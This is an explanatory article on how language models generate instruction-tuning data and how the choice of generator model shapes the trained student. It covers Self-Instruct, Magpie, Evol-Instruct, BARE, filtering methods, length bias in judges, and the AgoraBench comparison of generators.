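# Language models as generators of instruction-tuning data: how the choice of generator affects the trained model

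## What does it mean to train one language model on another's writing?

Instruction tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns to answer requests. Developers collect many instructions, each paired with a response, and train the model to produce similar responses. People wrote most of the early collections by hand, but language models now write a large share of the data. The model that writes the data is called the generator (many papers say "teacher"), and the model that trains on it is called the student. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

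The model being trained, called the student, learns by imitating the generator's writing, so the choice of generator can affect both how capable the student is and how it writes. Experiments are needed to find how large the effect is. The best model has not always written the best training data, though developers naturally guess that it will.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web text, books and code. This pre-training produces a base model, which writes fluently but only continues text. If a user types "Why is the sky red at sunset?", it may add four more quiz questions, because such questions often come in lists on the web. Microsoft AI (2026), describing its model MAI-Thinking-1, says that pre-training gives a model competence and knowledge but does not specify its behavior.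 *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which documents a model for Indian languages, says the model must still learn to follow a request, produce a final answer, call tools, keep up a conversation and reply in the right language and script.

Tuning can teach a model the form of an answer with little computation, but it did not give the small models in one experiment from *It's All Training* (2026) the knowledge to answer correctly. The researchers trained one 600-million-parameter base model on English Wikipedia and another on educational PDF documents. Neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions. To teach them the answer format, the researchers tuned both on about 140,000 conversations and practice questions, which added roughly 0.2 percent to the computation. Both still scored at chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

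This step usually uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes applying SFT directly to the base model, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts. The order varies. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six open models. For the largest, the developers used reinforcement learning first and SFT at the end to repair the remaining weaknesses.

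Each example is a simple pair of an instruction and a response. The instruction might be "Explain in two sentences why the sky looks red at sunset," and the response might be "At sunset, sunlight crosses much more air before it reaches you. The air scatters most of the blue light out of the beam, which leaves mainly red and orange." The post-training researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that SFT data sets have held on the order of a million prompts.

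### What the student copies

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, define the SFT loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, as an average over the data set. In simplified notation it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(\text{response}_k \mid \text{instruction}_k)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in the data set, $k$ indexes them, and $\theta$ is the student's parameters. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to the whole response, given the instruction. A model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm of this probability is a sum over the tokens of the response. *AutoMaster* (2026), a paper on automating post-training, describes a common way to compute the loss, which is to average it over the tokens of the assistant's output and use the user's text only as context.

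Suppose a response has two tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Training changes the student's parameters so that both probabilities rise and the average falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the same average, here 4, which is the value the student would get if it chose each token from four equally likely options. Perplexity is low when the student gives the tokens in a text high probabilities, and researchers use it to estimate, before training, how well a generator's responses suit a student.

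Every token has the same weight in this sum, so a response of 1,000 tokens has about ten times as much influence on the student as one of 100. The longest responses in a mixed data set can therefore dominate the training.

The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. The student lowers its loss only by making the generator's exact wording more probable, including its facts, phrasing and mistakes. *K2-Horizon* treats each token as a label for the text before it. On this view, "2+2=5" contains one wrong label, and a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of right ones. The paper gives this as a reason for leaving most of the generated pre-training data unverified. SFT likewise used all of the generated examples at first and returned to the correct ones in the final phase. Because the argument depends on wrong labels being a small proportion of the total, it applies better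 to an isolated mistake than to a habit that recurs across thousands of responses.

The same team found such habits in its own data. Its generators often mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that no instruction had specified, and in one snapshot this happened in 9.2 percent of examples. Many generators also called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. The developers reject such examples because a student trained on them would learn to react to instructions that its user never gave.

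Student models copy the generator's way of working as well as its phrases. *WorkFactory* (2026) trained the same base model on the same professional tasks, once with worked examples from GLM-5.3 and once with examples from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GLM-5.3 used more turns and tool calls than DeepSeek on the training tasks, and the student trained on its examples also used more of both than the other student on new tasks. Both students did far better than the base model.

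Distillation can also use more than text. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained its smaller model, Lightning, to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to its 128 most likely next tokens at each position. These probabilities show the student likely tokens that the larger model didn't write. Distillation on text leaves out those alternatives, but it needs no access to the generator's internals, so a developer can do it with any model that returns an answer. From here on, distillation means training on text.

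### How researchers score a student

A program can check a student's arithmetic but not the quality of a condolence letter. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers use other models for much of the grading. A reward model is trained to score responses as people would rate them. An LLM judge is a language model that grades a response or chooses between two. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the student's response to a reference response.

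In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against two human raters on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the raters 72 and 76 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. On summarization, the judge agreed with them 78 and 66 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another human rater, though the sample is small and both raters co-wrote the paper.

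Many experiments on generators use two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the student's responses with one from GPT-4 Turbo. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Its reference responses come from an older GPT-4, and the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. Small students score low against such references. For example, Alpaca 7B, an early student, wins 2.6 percent of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons.

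A known weakness of both benchmarks is that the judge prefers long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this by giving GPT-4 Turbo different instructions about length and comparing the results with its own standard responses. The model won 22.9 percent of the time when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible.

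Their remedy is a regression that estimates how much of each verdict comes from length. In simplified notation, the probability that model $m$ wins on instruction $x$ is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a_m + b_m \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + c_m \gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two responses and $s$ is the typical spread of that difference. The term $a_m$ stands for the quality of the model and $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the reference ones. With this correction GPT-4 Turbo's score moved only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The benchmark's ranking of models also came closer to the human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94.

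Length-controlled scores don't fully correct for length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled score ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending on the length requested. Arena-Hard's ordinary score has no such correction. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but the advantage disappeared once they controlled for length and formatting. They also found that a GPT-4 Turbo judge ranks OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters do, and Anthropic's lower.

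Generators are hard to compare because one that writes at length tends to produce a student that does the same, and such a student can win more often without being more useful. Xu and colleagues score their students by averaging the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the Arena-Hard win rate without length control, so length can still inflate half of their measure. They suspect that GPT-4 did poorly as a generator in their tests because its responses were short.

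### Why developers use generated data, and which generators they use

The most obvious reason to train one model on another's writing is cost. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that an example costs one or two cents when models produce it and about $1.30 when people do. Human annotation also takes longer, which slows development. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that generating responses for pools of 300,000 and 183,000 prompts took about 160 GPU-hours, or roughly 3,000 responses per GPU-hour.

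Generated data also includes kinds of text that people rarely produce, such as reasoning with every step written out and records of long sessions in which an assistant calls software tools. The mid-training data for *K2-Horizon*, used between pre-training and the final stages, includes 13.8 million examples with tools. Microsoft AI, however, uses no model-written text in pre-training and tries to remove it from the text it collects.

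Two open training reports from late 2026 show which generators developers now choose.

| Report | Kind of data | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | Tasks and worked examples for SFT | Mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Mathematics and science | Kimi K3 |
| | Mathematical proofs | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| | Competitive programming | GLM-5.2 |
| | Chat | Recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models |

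Most of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most come from Chinese companies. Elsewhere, NVIDIA names GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a source of step-by-step solutions in mathematics, code and science. NVIDIA picks its generators by subject, which suggests its developers don't think any one model is best for every subject.

### Instructions, responses and selection

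A generator can affect the finished data set through the instructions, through the responses and through the selection of examples.

Models have written instructions since early projects such as Self-Instruct and Alpaca, and the generators of *K2-Horizon* write both tasks and solutions. The instructions determine which tasks the student model is trained on. Lambert thinks good prompts are now often the hardest part of a dataset to obtain.

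Most controlled comparisons change only the responses. Xu and colleagues kept 100,000 instructions fixed and had different models answer them, so that any difference between the students came from the answers. Developers' own reports are harder to interpret. When NVIDIA replaced DeepSeek V4 Pro with Kimi K3 as its main generator for reasoning, the new student, Nemotron 3.5 Super, kept improving over several passes through the data, whereas the earlier student, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had largely stopped after one. The developers suspect that Kimi K3's denser reasoning takes longer to learn. But Nemotron 3.5 Super is also a smaller model than Nemotron 3 Ultra, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generator.

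Selection determines which generated examples the student is trained on. NVIDIA dropped all reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, which favors generators that write long responses, whether or not they are accurate. To test the effect of selection, Xu and colleagues drew five responses per instruction from one generator, Gemma-2-9b-it, and had a reward model pick the best and the worst. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 13.9 on the two chat benchmarks after training on the best responses, 13.8 after training on random ones and 12.0 after training on the worst. Picking the best responses therefore gained almost nothing over random sampling, but picking the worst did clear harm. If an experiment changes the instructions, the responses and the filter together, its results cannot be attributed to any one of them.

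## How do language models produce instructions and responses?

A generator can write a new instruction-response pair, answer an existing instruction, or improve an existing pair. AgoraBench, a benchmark that compares generators, tests these operations separately. Suppose a developer has one seed pair consisting of the instruction "Explain in two sentences why the sky looks red at sunset" and a correct response. The table shows what each operation might produce from it.

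| Operation | What the generator receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a new pair | The seed, as an example of a task | "Explain in two sentences why leaves turn red in autumn," and a response |
| Answering a given instruction | The seed's instruction alone | A new response about the sunset |
| Improving an existing pair | The seed's instruction and a request to make it harder | "Explain in two sentences why the sky looks red at sunset but blue at noon," and a response |

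### Creating new pairs

Many later methods build on *Self-Instruct* by Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022). The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked instance. Their program then repeatedly drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier by the model, and put them in a prompt as examples for GPT-3. Because GPT-3 was a base model, it continued the series with new instructions. If one of the eight was about a sunset, for example, it might add one about autumn leaves.

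The model then wrote an input, if the task needed one, and an output. For most tasks it wrote the input first. In classification tasks, this order produced examples skewed toward one label. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, the model usually wrote sentences without any. The researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to fit.

A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In its usual form it is

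$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{m + n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts in words, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both, with gaps allowed. The instruction about autumn leaves has 10 words and the sunset seed has 11. They share six in order ("explain in two sentences why … red"), which gives 12/21, or 0.57, so the new instruction passes. "Explain in two sentences why the sky looks blue at noon" scores 0.82 and fails, although it asks something different. "Why does the evening sky turn red? Keep it short" scores only 0.38 and passes, although it asks the same thing as the seed. The filter removes near-copies but can't recognize a paraphrase.

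The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the outputs were correct, and 54 percent of the examples were valid in every part. Tuning GPT-3 on this flawed data still raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human-written data. The original GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so even flawed examples could teach it the form of an answer.

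Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) kept the 175 seeds from *Self-Instruct* but gave them to text-davinci-003, a newer OpenAI model that could already follow instructions. The team used a simpler and cheaper procedure to generate 52,000 examples, then tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on them. In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 was tuned on data it had generated itself, whereas Alpaca was tuned on data from a different and more capable model. *Unnatural Instructions*, a parallel project, also used an instruction-tuned model to write its data and tested swapping one generator for another.

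New instructions tend to resemble the seeds. One remedy is persona prompting, which puts a short description of a person before the request. The generator might write a question about why people take a red evening sky as a sign of good weather if the description is of a sailor, or about which pigments match a sunset if it is of a painter.

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) tested personas with GPT-4o as the generator. The researchers measured variety by turning each text into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. A lower average means a more varied data set. For school mathematics problems, personas lowered the average from 0.427 to 0.308, but the researchers found that the problems differed mainly in their stories and little in their mathematics. For example, a problem about a sailor and a problem about a painter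 might both require multiplying 12 by 5.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) uses no seeds. A chat model takes its input in a fixed template, in which special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely text after that marker is a user's question, so the model writes one. The program then puts the question into the complete template and collects the model's response. Because the method needs control over the raw template, the researchers designed it for open-weight models.

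The reason this works is not obvious, since developers often leave the user's text out of the training loss. The researchers suspect that models still retain some memory of the instructions in their training data. Without a seed, a question about sunsets would appear only by chance, but a developer can steer the subject with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. The researchers did this for mathematics, code and translation.

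Magpie can produce 1,000 examples for about 12 cents with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, or about $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter version. To compare Magpie with Self-Instruct, Xu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter generator to make 100,000 examples by each method and trained the same base model on each set. The model trained on Magpie data had a length-controlled win rate of 20.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.2 percent for the model trained on Self-Instruct data. The researchers attribute the difference to the narrow range of instructions that Self-Instruct's seeds produced. Self-Instruct also tends to produce short outputs (they averaged 19 words in the original data), which may explain part of the gap.

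Magpie's questions are the generator's predictions of what users would ask, and more than half of those in the larger generator's set were requests for information. Mathematics was scarcer, and the student model was weaker at it as a result. After training on 300,000 filtered examples, the student scored 47.9 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 71.7 percent. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the student's score to 63.1 percent.

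### Answering given instructions

A developer who already has good instructions needs to generate only the responses. The instructions may come from real users, textbooks or an older data set, and the generator answers each one. In the sunset example, the developer would replace the old response with one from a better model.

Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs that GPT-3 had written for their dataset but replaced all the outputs with new ones from a later version of InstructGPT. GPT-3 tuned on the new outputs did 10 percent better in human evaluation than GPT-3 tuned on the old ones.

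A more recent experiment separates the value of new answers from that of new questions. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) used four reasoning data sets, each with a different student model of seven or eight billion parameters. They compared training each student on 1,000 of the original questions and answers, on original questions with generated answers, and on generated questions and answers. Replacing only the answers brought large gains. The researchers think the main reasons are better formatting and clear step-by-step reasoning, which some of the original answers lacked. If so, part of the gain came from writing out the working, which a weaker generator might also have done.

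On one data set, the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Students trained on new questions and answers did slightly worse on it than students trained on new answers alone, because some of the new questions were of lower quality. This is weak evidence for a general rule, especially as the team generated the Game of 24 questions by a special procedure. Unlike new answers, new questions let a data set grow beyond its original questions. The same team later built training sets of up to 10,000 examples this way.

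The choice of model for the answers can matter even when the questions stay the same. Xu and colleagues took one of their filtered Magpie sets, whose questions and answers both came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer the questions instead. The student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by about a third, from 22.7 to 15.0 percent, although the researchers rate Qwen as about as capable as Llama or slightly weaker. They nevertheless concluded that Magpie depends little on the response generator, because the new student still beat those trained on the other instruction data sets in their comparison.

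A model can also write an instruction for an existing human response. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model read web documents and write an instruction that each one could answer. For example, an encyclopedia paragraph about scattered light might become the response to "Why are sunsets red?" The model then selected the best pairs for training. Because the student learns from human prose, the generator has less influence on the student's style, though it still determines what question each text is supposed to answer.

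### Improving existing pairs

People seldom write hard instructions in large numbers, because it is tiring and takes expertise. Evol-Instruct, which *WizardLM* (2023) introduced, has a model make easy instructions harder. For each instruction, the program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five of them make the task more demanding:

- add a constraint
- deepen the question
- replace general ideas with more specific ones
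- require more steps of reasoning
- add complicated input, such as a table or code

The sixth is for writing a new instruction in the same field but on a rarer subject. Given the sunset seed, a model might write "Explain in two sentences why the Moon looks copper-colored during a total lunar eclipse."

The prompts ask for something only "a bit harder" and limit the addition to 10 to 20 words. Without this limit, the data would fill with extremely complex instructions, which the researchers believe would make the student less able to handle ordinary ones. Difficulty builds over several rounds of rewriting. The first rewrite of the sunset instruction might add "and say why the same sky looks blue at noon," and the second might ask for the answer in words an eight-year-old would understand. After each rewrite, the same model answers the new instruction.

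The program discards a rewrite in any of these cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original.
- The response contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that the model could not answer.
- The response contains only punctuation and common function words.
- The instruction has copied phrases such as "given prompt" from the rewriting prompt.

When an attempt fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool to be tried again in the next round. The team started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had 250,000 after four rounds, which took about 624,000 calls to ChatGPT.

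The team tested the data by tuning LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the examples and comparing it with Vicuna, which was the same base model tuned on 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Human raters preferred the team's model, whose win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test set but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set. A later comparison by Xu and colleagues does not support a general advantage for Evol-Instruct data. They tuned Llama-3-8B separately on Evol-Instruct data and on conversations from the same source as Vicuna's, and the Evol-Instruct model had the lower length-controlled win rate, 8.5 percent against 9.7 percent.

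A generator can also correct a pair without making it harder. For example, if a draft said that the evening sky is red because the Sun is closer to the Earth then, a refining model would keep the topic, correct the physics and tidy the wording.

### How developers filter the results

Filtering with rules takes the least compute. Besides checking for similarity, Wang and colleagues dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model could not handle, and outputs that just repeated the input. They also dropped instances that had the same input but different outputs. A rule can check that a response to the sunset instruction has exactly two sentences, but not whether the explanation is right.

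For that, developers often use another model. In *Magpie*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each instruction for clarity and difficulty, and a reward model scored the responses. One filter removed responses with very low scores, such as refusals and endless repetition. Another compared two scores:

$$\text{reward difference} = r^* - r_{\text{base}}$$

Here $r^*$ is the score of the generated response, and $r_{\text{base}}$ is the score of an untuned base model's response to the same instruction. A positive difference means the generated response is better than the base model's, so the student may have something to learn from it.

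Filtering brought modest benefits. For data from the 70-billion-parameter generator, six combinations of filters gave length-controlled win rates between 23.2 and 25.2 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for the same amount of unfiltered data. No combination was best on every benchmark. For data from the smaller generator, filtering raised this win rate by less than a point and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score. Most combinations also kept only the longest of the remaining responses, so they selected for length as well as quality.

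Reward models may be biased toward long answers, as Kessler and colleagues found with theirs on the Game of 24. When they used its scores to choose examples for the generator to imitate, the resulting student models did worse than when the examples were chosen at random.

The most reliable way to filter generated data is to have a program check the answers, as was done for the Game of 24. The generator, OpenAI's o3-mini, started from a solved problem and worked backward. For example, given 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, it would replace the first two numbers with unknowns. Their product must be 104, so 26 and 4 also work, and the new problem is to make 24 from 26, 4, 10 and 8. A program then checked the arithmetic. o3-mini solved only 22.6 percent of the test problems, but a student model trained on 6,000 examples solved 85.0 percent. The student could outperform its generator because constructing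 a problem around a known solution is easier than solving a new one, and because a program could check the results.

### Why instruction-tuned generators vary less than base models

A base model learns to continue the writing of millions of people, so its samples differ in voice, subject and quality. Instruction tuning and preference tuning then make one kind of response more probable, usually a clear, polite and well-organized one. That helps a user who wants a single good answer, but a developer who asks the model for 10,000 film reviews may get the same few reviews many times.

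In *EPSVEC*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while developing a way to generate text that resembles private data without exposing it. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B write film reviews and counted the different three-word openings. The instruction-tuned model used far fewer different openings than human reviewers, and the share of new openings fell quickly as it wrote more reviews.

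An LLM judge still rated these reviews above the human ones for quality. A filter that relies on such a judge could keep the uniform reviews and throw out the more natural ones. The generated reviews were also too simple. People often mix praise with complaint, but a classifier trained on real reviews could tell almost perfectly whether each generated review was positive or negative.

Base models are harder to control. They drift from the requested format and usually need examples in the prompt. Given two examples, the base model's reviews scored 28.6 out of 100 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated text resembles real text, and the instruction-tuned model's scored 0.8. The classifiers trained on these reviews differed much less, with accuracies on real reviews of 86.3 percent for the base model's data and 84.4 percent for the instruction-tuned model's. When Banayeeanzade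 and colleagues applied their full method, the instruction-tuned model's data produced the better classifier for the same film reviews, but the base model's data did for business reviews from Yelp.

BARE, short for Base-Refine, tries to get variety from a base model and quality from an instruction-tuned model. The base model writes a rough draft of a new pair from three examples. The instruction-tuned model then edits each draft separately, with instructions to correct errors and remove ambiguity without changing the theme.

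Zhu and colleagues first confirmed that the base version of Llama-3.1-70B generally writes more varied text than the instruction-tuned version. When asked for 500 messages of the kind found in 20 internet discussion groups, the base version covered 19 of the groups and the tuned version 14. The base version's school mathematics problems were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.313 against 0.421, even though the tuned version ran at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. The base version's problems were just as varied after editing, at 0.305. The exception was a coding task, where the base version repeated itself more than the tuned version because it copied phrases from its examples.

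The team then trained a one-billion-parameter student on 1,000 mathematics problems from each procedure and tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K.

| Model that wrote the draft | Model that edited it | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | None | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | None | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | None | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | Same model | 25.4% |
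| Llama-3.1-70B, base | Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Base-model drafts were useless here without editing. After editing, they yielded scores four to five points higher than drafts from the tuned model, whichever model did the editing. With 500 questions, gaps of that size are less than twice their standard error, though the agreement between the two comparisons strengthens the evidence somewhat. Using GPT-4o instead of Llama as the editor raised scores slightly more, by five to six points.

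The paper's main claim is a 101 percent improvement over using data from an instruction-tuned model alone. This is calculated from a score of 17.8 percent, given elsewhere in the paper, for the student trained on that model's data. The table gives 22.4 percent instead, which would make the improvement 60 percent.

BARE's advantage also varied by task. With 70-billion-parameter Llama models in both roles, BARE scored 79 percent on medical questions, compared with 73 percent for the instruction-tuned model alone. It scored slightly lower than the instruction-tuned model on general-knowledge questions (54 versus 55 percent) and on predicting the output of code (25.6 versus 26.0 percent). The medical and general-knowledge tests had only 100 questions each, so of these results only the gain on school mathematics is large enough to be convincing.

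## Does a stronger model write better training data?

Stronger models often write better training data, but a model's own test scores are a poor guide to the quality of its data. Two controlled studies from 2024 reached this conclusion. One compared six generators on three kinds of work, and the other compared 20 generators on a single kind. The rankings of those older models are now mainly of historical interest, but experiments from 2026 found that weaker models sometimes write better data than stronger ones among newer models too.

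### How AgoraBench measures a generator

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine settings, one for each combination of three operations (creating new instruction-response pairs, answering given instructions and improving existing pairs) and three domains (mathematics, code and general instruction following). In each setting, every generator received the same prompt and seed data and wrote 10,000 examples.

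The researchers then trained the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, separately on each set of examples. They did not filter the examples, because they wanted to measure each generator's raw output. They tested each trained model on two benchmarks in its domain: GSM8K and the harder MATH for mathematics, MBPP and HumanEval for code, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for instruction following.

To compare gains across such different tests, Kim and colleagues introduced a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

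$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{base model's score}}{\text{reference model's score} - \text{base model's score}} \times 100$$

The reference model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model, reportedly on more than 10 million human-curated examples. Suppose the base model scores 20 on a test, the reference model 60 and the student 40. The student gained 20 points over the base model and the reference model gained 40, so the student's PGR is 50 percent. A PGR above 100 percent means that the student beats the reference model, and a negative PGR means that it does worse than the base model. The base model's prompt includes a few solved examples, because it can't do the tests without them, but the student's prompt has none. A student can therefore have a negative PGR even though it has learned to answer without examples.

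PGR also depends on the size of the gap between the base model and the reference model. If the base model scores 60 and the reference model 65, a gain of two points counts as 40 percent. If the reference model scores 80, the same two points count as 10 percent. A small gain in one domain can therefore outweigh a larger gain in another when PGR is averaged across domains.

### What the six generators achieved

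The table gives each generator's average score on the same six tests, followed by the average PGR of the students trained on its data.

| Generator | Own test average | PGR, creating pairs | PGR, answering instructions | PGR, improving pairs | PGR, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.8% | 35.2% | 6.7% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 24.1% | 28.8% | 17.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 25.3% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 19.2% |
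| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 10.1% | 24.0% | −0.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 24.9% | 21.5% | −4.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 22.8% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |

GPT-4o was the best generator for creating pairs and for answering instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best for improving existing pairs. GPT-4o came first in five of the nine settings, Claude in three and GPT-4o-mini in one. (The paper's text gives Claude's result for improving code as 21.8 percent, but its table lists that figure under instruction following and has 16.1 percent for code.) Improving pairs was the hardest to do well. Training on math pairs improved by Llama-3.1-70B gave a PGR of −21.8 percent, meaning the student did considerably worse than the untrained base model.

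Surprisingly, Llama-3.1-8B was a better generator overall than the 405-billion-parameter version, although it scored far lower than the other five models on the tests themselves. Nearly all of its advantage came from one of the nine settings, creating new coding pairs, where its data gave a PGR of 55.7 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the larger model's data. Over the other eight settings, the smaller and larger models averaged 11.0 and 11.1 percent respectively, and the larger model was ahead in five. The results are stronger evidence that the larger model's size didn't help than that the smaller model is a better generator.

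It is unclear why the 405-billion-parameter model did so badly at creating coding pairs. A GPT-4o judge gave its answers an average of 3.74 out of 5, compared with only 2.51 for the smaller model's, so the answers were not the problem. Its instructions were the most repetitive of the six, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for the smaller model's. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's coding instructions were almost as varied as the smaller model's, at 0.49, and the student trained on its data still had a PGR of only 23.4 percent. The judge rated Claude's coding problems the hardest of all, and they may have been poor preparation for MBPP, which tests short, basic programs.

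The study lists only one random seed for training, so the result in any single setting may be partly due to chance. In another setting, the design probably hid differences between the generators. When the task was to create pairs, the researchers trained each student on the seed examples as well as the new ones. In mathematics there were 14,856 seed examples and only 10,000 generated ones, so most of the training data was the same for every student.

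### Why solving problems says little about writing data

Llama's reversal makes the link between solving and generating look weaker than it may be. The three best solvers in the table are also the three best generators, in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation gives a number for this kind of agreement:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The AgoraBench rankings differ only for Llama-3.1-405B, which is fourth as a solver and sixth as a generator, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is sixth as a solver and fourth as a generator. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. That is a fairly close match, but with six models a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant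 at the usual 5 percent level. The sample is therefore too small to show whether the two abilities are linked.

Kim and colleagues used linear regression instead and found no significant relationship between the overall averages. Across all 54 individual results (six generators in nine settings), a generator's test scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in PGR. Benchmark scores are therefore a weak basis for choosing a generator for a particular job.

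Next, the researchers asked whether the data itself would be a better predictor. They took nine measurements for each data set: three of response quality, two of instruction difficulty, two of the variety of the texts, the perplexity of the responses under the base model, and the generator's own test scores. Because many of these overlap, the researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces them with a few weighted combinations called components.

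Two figures from this analysis are easy to confuse:

- The top five components captured 93.4 percent of the variation among the nine measurements. This figure shows only that five numbers can stand in for nine with little loss. The paper describes it as variation in the benchmark's results, but principal component analysis of the measurements does not involve the students' scores.
- A regression on those five components explained 32.5 percent of the variation in PGR (an R² of 0.325). This is the figure for how well the data predicts the student's gain, and it leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained. It may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted the regression to the same results that they used to judge it.

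No single measurement stood out as a predictor of student performance. For example, when the generators improved coding pairs, responses from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the highest perplexity (3.6 and 5.5), meaning they were the least predictable to the base model, and their students did worse than the base model. Claude's responses had the lowest perplexity, 2.5, and its student did best. But when the generators answered coding instructions, Claude's student again did best even though its responses had the second-highest perplexity, 3.5.

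### Prompts, quantity and filtering

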